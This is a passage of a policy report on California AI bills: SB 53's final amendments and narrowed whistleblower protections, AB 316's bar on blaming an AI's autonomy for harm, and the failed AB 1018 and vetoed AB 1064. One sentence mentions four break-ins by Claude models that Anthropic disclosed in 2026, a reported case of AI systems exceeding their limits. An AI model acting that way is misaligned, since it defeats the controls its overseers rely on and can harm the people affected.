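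Even a close match does not prove that the coalition caused a change. Adam Billen of Encode told the Privacy Committee that the final amendments came out of negotiations with the governor's administration and stakeholders, according to CalMatters' transcript of the September 11 hearing, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Wiener had good reason to accept whatever the governor's staff wanted, whether or not CalChamber wanted it too.

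### Who can still blow the whistle

The whistleblower protections that Judiciary had approved without opposition also became narrower. The San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* dated the change to between September 2 and 5. Early drafts had protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer. The final law protects only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". According to the article, Gandhi said companies had wanted to reduce the risk of bad publicity and exposed trade secrets.

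CalChamber's coalition still thought the section unnecessary, writing in September that existing law already covered AI safety. It cited a California law on unsafe working conditions and the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Neither fills the gap Calvin had described. The first protects people who report dangers at work and the second mainly covers fraud against shareholders, so an engineer who reports that a model could help someone build a weapon may not be protected by either.

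The final law closes the gap for some employees. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the bill makes safety and reporting duties legally binding, so existing whistleblower law protects any employee who reports that a company has violated them. But only safety staff are protected when they report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticizes the law for excluding contractors, consultants and external auditors. Outside testers may be among the first to find a dangerous capability, so excluding them seems inconsistent with the purpose of the whistleblower protections.

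### Anthropic's support, and passage

Anthropic, which had not appeared on Judiciary's lists for SB 1047, supported SB 53. It wrote in its letter that the bill would put into law practices that it and other leading developers already followed. It argued that without such a law, companies might cut back their safety and disclosure programs to compete. Anthropic had an interest in this outcome, because a law that matches a company's existing practices requires little change from that company and stops its competitors from doing less.

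On September 11, Dixon asked Wiener why the large platforms had taken no position, and Wiener said he could not speak for them. They may have seen little need to take one, since trade groups paid by at least one of them, Google, were already opposing the bill.

The Privacy Committee approved the final text 12–1 that day, and the Assembly passed it 59–7 on September 12. Dixon and Irwin voted for it, but Macedo is not among the 59 supporters listed in FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). The Senate agreed to the Assembly's changes 29–8 on September 13. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

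The law's first year is hard to judge from outside. Developers report incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but those reports are exempt from the public records law, and the first anonymized summary is not due until January 1, 2027. Anthropic may not have had to report the four break-ins by Claude models that it disclosed in 2026, because a loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or injury. The Institute for Law & AI doubts that reports will achieve much, since the office has no clear power to make companies change their behavior. It is also unclear whether the law has harmed the industry. Chamber of Progress had warned that it could push AI development out of California, but the final text gives companies little reason to leave. The law applies to anyone doing business in the state, lets large developers build on documents they already publish, and places much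 lighter requirements on developers with revenue of $500 million or less.

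## Bills on who can be sued for harm done by AI, 2024 to 2026

SB 1047 and SB 53 dealt with catastrophes and left most enforcement to the attorney general. Three Assembly bills of 2025 dealt with more ordinary harm, such as a car crash, an unfair job rejection or a chatbot endangering a child. The committee heard AB 316 on March 25, and AB 1018 and AB 1064 on April 29, about two months before SB 53 reached it. The committee passed all three Assembly bills, but only AB 316 became law.

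### AB 316: blaming the AI

Maggy Krell, a Democrat, wrote AB 316 to stop defendants from arguing that an AI system had caused harm autonomously. The rule covers anyone who developed, modified or used the system. Krell told the committee that the bill created no new grounds for suing and did not change what a plaintiff had to prove.

The committee analysis, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 316* (2025), explains the bill using the example of an imaginary company, XYZ Corp., that makes navigation software for self-driving cars. To save money, XYZ skips some recommended safety tests. A car using the software comes to an unmarked road closure, speeds up instead of stopping, and badly injures a pedestrian.

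To win a negligence case, the pedestrian must show that XYZ had a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the injury and the resulting losses. AB 316 bars XYZ from arguing that the software's decision to accelerate was an independent cause for which the company was not responsible. XYZ could still argue that its testing was reasonable, or that the carmaker shared the blame for not fitting a manual override.

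Staff knew of no American case in which a defendant had tried the autonomy argument. Their one example was from Canada, where Air Canada's chatbot had promised a customer a discount that the airline did not offer. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity", which a tribunal rejected in 2024. The Children's Advocacy Institute, one of the bill's sponsors, wanted to settle the question before American courts had to. It wrote that courts had taken 25 years to decide that Amazon's marketplace was subject to the same product liability laws as a corner store.

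Both main witnesses supported the bill. Marc Berkman spoke for the Organization for Social Media Safety, another sponsor, and Leora Gershenzon for the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy. Gershenzon cited the Ford Pinto, a car whose faulty gas tanks caused fires, and said Ford could not have escaped responsibility by blaming the tank. The Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents trial lawyers, also supported the bill, as did the California Federation of Labor Unions and the California Nurses Association.

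Opponents spoke only briefly at the hearing. In CalMatters' transcript, Robert Boykin of TechNet says the group was worried about strict liability and was talking with Krell's office. Chamber of Progress gave only its position. It later told the Privacy Committee that the bill "puts the cart before the horse" by restricting defenses before lawmakers had decided when people could sue.

Staff disagreed with TechNet about strict liability. To win under strict liability, the pedestrian would have to show that XYZ's software was a product with a defective design, and neither the courts nor the bill had settled whether AI counts as a product. In a pending Florida case over a teenager's suicide, the chatbot company Character.AI had argued that it provided a service, not a product. AB 316 would not have affected that defense, because the company had not blamed the chatbot's autonomy.

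TechNet had a better point about foreseeability. Companies are generally liable for negligence only if they could have foreseen the harm, and the bill's original text did not make clear whether a defendant could still argue that its AI had behaved unforeseeably. The committee's staff called that argument "a contention this bill seeks to foreclose."

The committee passed AB 316 without amendments, 12–0. Dixon, the Republican vice chair, called it "important foundational work". The only later votes against it came from two Democrats, Josh Lowenthal and Tina McKinnor.

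CalChamber joined the opposition after the Judiciary hearing. CalChamber and TechNet wrote that courts might exclude evidence about an AI system even when that evidence was relevant to causation, foreseeability or the fault of other parties. On September 2, Krell added a provision that defendants could still present all three kinds of evidence. XYZ could therefore argue that no reasonable developer would have foreseen the road closure, but not that the software's autonomy excused the company. That distinction may be hard to apply when nobody can explain why a model acted as it did.

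Both groups were still listed as opponents after the amendment. The Senate passed the bill 38–0, the Assembly agreed to the changes 78–0, and Newsom signed it on October 13, 2025.

### AB 1018: labor's case and the employers' reply

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1018 would have regulated automated decision systems, software that scores or ranks people to help decide who gets a job, a loan, housing or health care. It would have required developers to test their systems for bias. Businesses and agencies would have had to tell people when they use these systems and let people opt out or appeal. SEIU California and TechEquity Action sponsored the bill, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 1018* (2025).

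Bauer-Kahan told the committee that Amazon had once trained a hiring tool on the resumes of its technical staff, most of whom were men, and that the tool had learned to prefer men. Amazon tested the tool, found the bias and did not use it. Bauer-Kahan wanted every company to do the same. She also claimed that 99 percent of corporations used such tools and that the tools made "well over half of the decisions in our lives", but gave no source for either figure.

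Krystal Coles, who works on state housing programs and sits on the board of SEIU Local 1000, presented labor's case. According to CalMatters' transcript, she said that public employees often have to use new technology that nobody has properly checked, and that it works best when they have a say in how it is introduced. She said members had reported that an AI system made mistakes in disability evaluations, which a person then had to correct. Coles wanted people to keep reviewing such decisions because software cannot fully understand someone's medical history or circumstances.

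The other main witness in favor was Charlotte Burrows, who had chaired the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission until January 2025 and spoke only for herself. The commission had found online tests that disabled applicants could not take and scheduling software that did not allow time for prayer or for pregnant workers to rest. In one case, a tutoring company's system had automatically rejected women over 55 and men over 60.

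Ronak Daylami of CalChamber replied that these forms of discrimination were already illegal. CalChamber supported impact assessments, which examine a system for bias and other risks, but only for high-risk uses. Daylami argued that the bill had grown into "a de facto restraint" on technology that could reduce human bias, which is harder to detect and correct. She called the rules on notices, opt-outs and appeals unworkable. Appeals would have let someone get a human to correct the kind of mistake Coles described, so labor would have lost much of what it wanted if they were removed.

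Julian Canete, president of the California Hispanic Chambers of Commerce, focused on cost. He said restaurants used automated systems to manage inventory and staff schedules, and that new rules might make it cheaper to do this work by hand. The inventory example seems misplaced, since ordering supplies is not a decision about someone's job or home. Scheduling is closer to the bill's purpose, as Burrows' examples showed.

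CalChamber had labeled AB 1018 a "cost driver". Kalra doubted that it was one and joked that CalChamber might have dropped the label "job killer" because the earlier bills had not killed any jobs.

Most of the other opponents gave only their positions:

- **Opposed outright:** TechNet, Chamber of Progress, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, and groups representing staffing agencies, advertisers, broadband providers and security companies, among others.
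- **Oppose unless amended:** the state associations of hospitals, doctors, bankers and credit unions, as well as Kaiser Permanente and the Advanced Medical Technology Association.

Bauer-Kahan said employers were more likely to be in the second group because they were legally responsible for discrimination and did not want to buy biased tools. That may explain the position of some hospitals and banks. But CalChamber, the Hispanic Chambers and the staffing agencies also represent employers, and they opposed the bill outright.

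### Intent, audits and the committee's vote

Rick Chavez Zbur, a Democrat, asked the most detailed questions. Business groups worried that the bill would change the legal definition of discrimination, which in some cases requires intent. Zbur asked how a law on automated systems could require intent, since software has none. He thought the bill had to cover disparate impact, which occurs when a seemingly neutral practice disadvantages one group.

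Daylami answered that CalChamber only wanted to keep existing law. She said California's employment law already covers disparate impact, while its law on discrimination by businesses sometimes requires intent. Burrows agreed with Zbur that most cases would involve disparate impact, and the tutoring company was the only example of deliberate programming she could recall. She said employers often do not know how their software reaches its decisions, so a worker has little chance of proving intent.

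The committee amendments, which Bauer-Kahan accepted at the start, brought the bill's definitions closer to existing civil rights law. Daylami said CalChamber appreciated the change. She still objected that several agencies could enforce the bill and that it would not override local rules.

Zbur asked Bauer-Kahan to consider a single statewide standard and to reconsider whether companies needed outside auditors or could assess themselves. He was concerned that there were too few auditors for a competitive market. She replied that she had a separate bill to set up a system for auditors, and that she expected to meet CalChamber the following week. Zbur voted for AB 1018 on the understanding that she would keep working on it.

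The committee passed the bill 8–3, according to LegiPlex. The bill had far less support than AB 316.

### Why AB 1018 did not become law

The Assembly passed AB 1018 50–16 in June, and the bill reached the Senate floor in September. By then its cost to government had become a serious problem. CalMatters reported that the Judicial Council, which sets policy for the state's courts, expected the bill to cost up to $300 million a year. Legislative staff thought state and local agencies and the courts might have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars.

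These figures are hard to reconcile with a California Department of Technology report that no state agency used high-risk automated systems. If the report was right, state agencies should have had little to pay for, although the courts and local governments might still have faced large costs. CalMatters noted evidence against the report.

The Judicial Council of California took an "oppose unless amended" position on the bill (*Senate Floor Alert*, 2025), although it agreed that people should not hand their decisions over to automated systems. The council had no commercial interest in selling the software.

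Bauer-Kahan paused AB 1018 on September 12, 2025. Her office's *1018 Legislative Update* (2025) said she wanted more time with the groups involved and with the governor's office. The next day, Wiener, who had voted for the bill in the Senate Judiciary Committee, had it moved to the inactive file. Bauer-Kahan's 2024 bill on the same subject, AB 2930, had also failed to pass the Senate.

The bill returned on August 21, 2026, with amendments that substantially narrowed it, according to the Orange County Business Council's notice *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated* (2026). One amendment added an exemption related to HIPAA, the federal medical privacy law. Senators amended the bill again on August 28, and it was ready for a final Senate vote two days later, according to FastDemocracy.

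The bill never won that vote. It failed to pass by the end-of-session deadline and is dead, according to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*. The association still lists itself as an opponent, through a coalition, despite the HIPAA exemption. Even the last version required developers to carry out impact assessments, according to GovBuddy's *AB 1018*. Daylami had told the committee in 2025 that CalChamber supported such assessments in the right situations, but this agreement in principle was not enough to save the bill.

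Labor also pursued narrower bills. The Assembly Judiciary Committee's 2025 index lists SB 7, on automated decisions at work, and two bills on workplace surveillance, AB 1221 and AB 1331. Newsom vetoed SB 7.

### AB 1064 and private lawsuits

AB 1064, also by Bauer-Kahan, restricted children's access to companion chatbots, AI programs that imitate a friend or romantic partner. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families, sponsored the bill and considers these chatbots too dangerous for anyone under 18. The committee passed AB 1064 and five other Bauer-Kahan bills on April 29, according to *Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan Bills Advance in Committee Hearings* (Office of Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan, 2025).

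The final version would have let the attorney general seek penalties and let harmed children or their parents sue. Technology groups generally prefer to leave enforcement to public officials. At the same April hearing, TechNet's Dylan Hoffman welcomed a change of that kind to AB 1137, a bill on reporting child sexual abuse material. Hoffman added that a platform should not face a lawsuit over a minor technical failure outside its control. Supporters of private lawsuits worry that a family may have no remedy if the attorney general lacks the time or money to take its case.

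Newsom vetoed AB 1064 on October 13, 2025, the day he signed AB 316. He objected that AB 1064's restrictions were so broad that they might amount to a ban on minors using companion chatbots. He also signed SB 243, a narrower bill on companion chatbots that allows private lawsuits, so the right to sue was probably not why he vetoed AB 1064.

Families can still sue chatbot companies under ordinary tort law, and AB 316 prevents those companies from arguing as a defense that the chatbot acted autonomously. But families have to show negligence or a defective product, whereas AB 1064 would have given them specific rules to enforce.

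### Who took part in both fights

The main business opponents were the same on the frontier bills as on AB 316 and AB 1018. The supporters overlapped less.

| Group | SB 1047 and SB 53 | AB 316 | AB 1018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CalChamber | Opposed SB 1047; oppose unless amended on SB 53 | Opposed | Opposed |
| TechNet | Opposed SB 1047; oppose unless amended on SB 53 | Opposed | Opposed |
| Chamber of Progress | Opposed both | Opposed | Opposed |
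| Economic Security California Action | Sponsored both | Supported | Supported |
| TechEquity | Supported SB 1047 | Supported | Sponsored |
| SEIU California | Supported SB 1047 | No position listed | Sponsored |

Encode, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Secure AI Project, which worked on the frontier bills, are not on the list of supporters for AB 316 and did not speak at the hearing on AB 1018. Andreessen Horowitz was also absent from both. The California Federation of Labor Unions supported AB 316 and AB 1018 but did not testify before the committee on SB 1047 or SB 53. Banks, hospitals and staffing agencies joined the opposition to AB 1018, which would have regulated them as users of AI.

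The Civil Justice Association of California's absence from the listed opponents of AB 316 is more surprising, because it had opposed SB 1047 even though that bill gave private parties no right to sue. Its representative was at the March 25 hearing to oppose AB 251, Kalra's bill to make it easier to prove elder abuse when a care facility had destroyed evidence. The Consumer Attorneys of California co-sponsored that bill. AB 251 could have changed the outcome of existing kinds of cases, while AB 316 removed a defense that no American company was known to have used.
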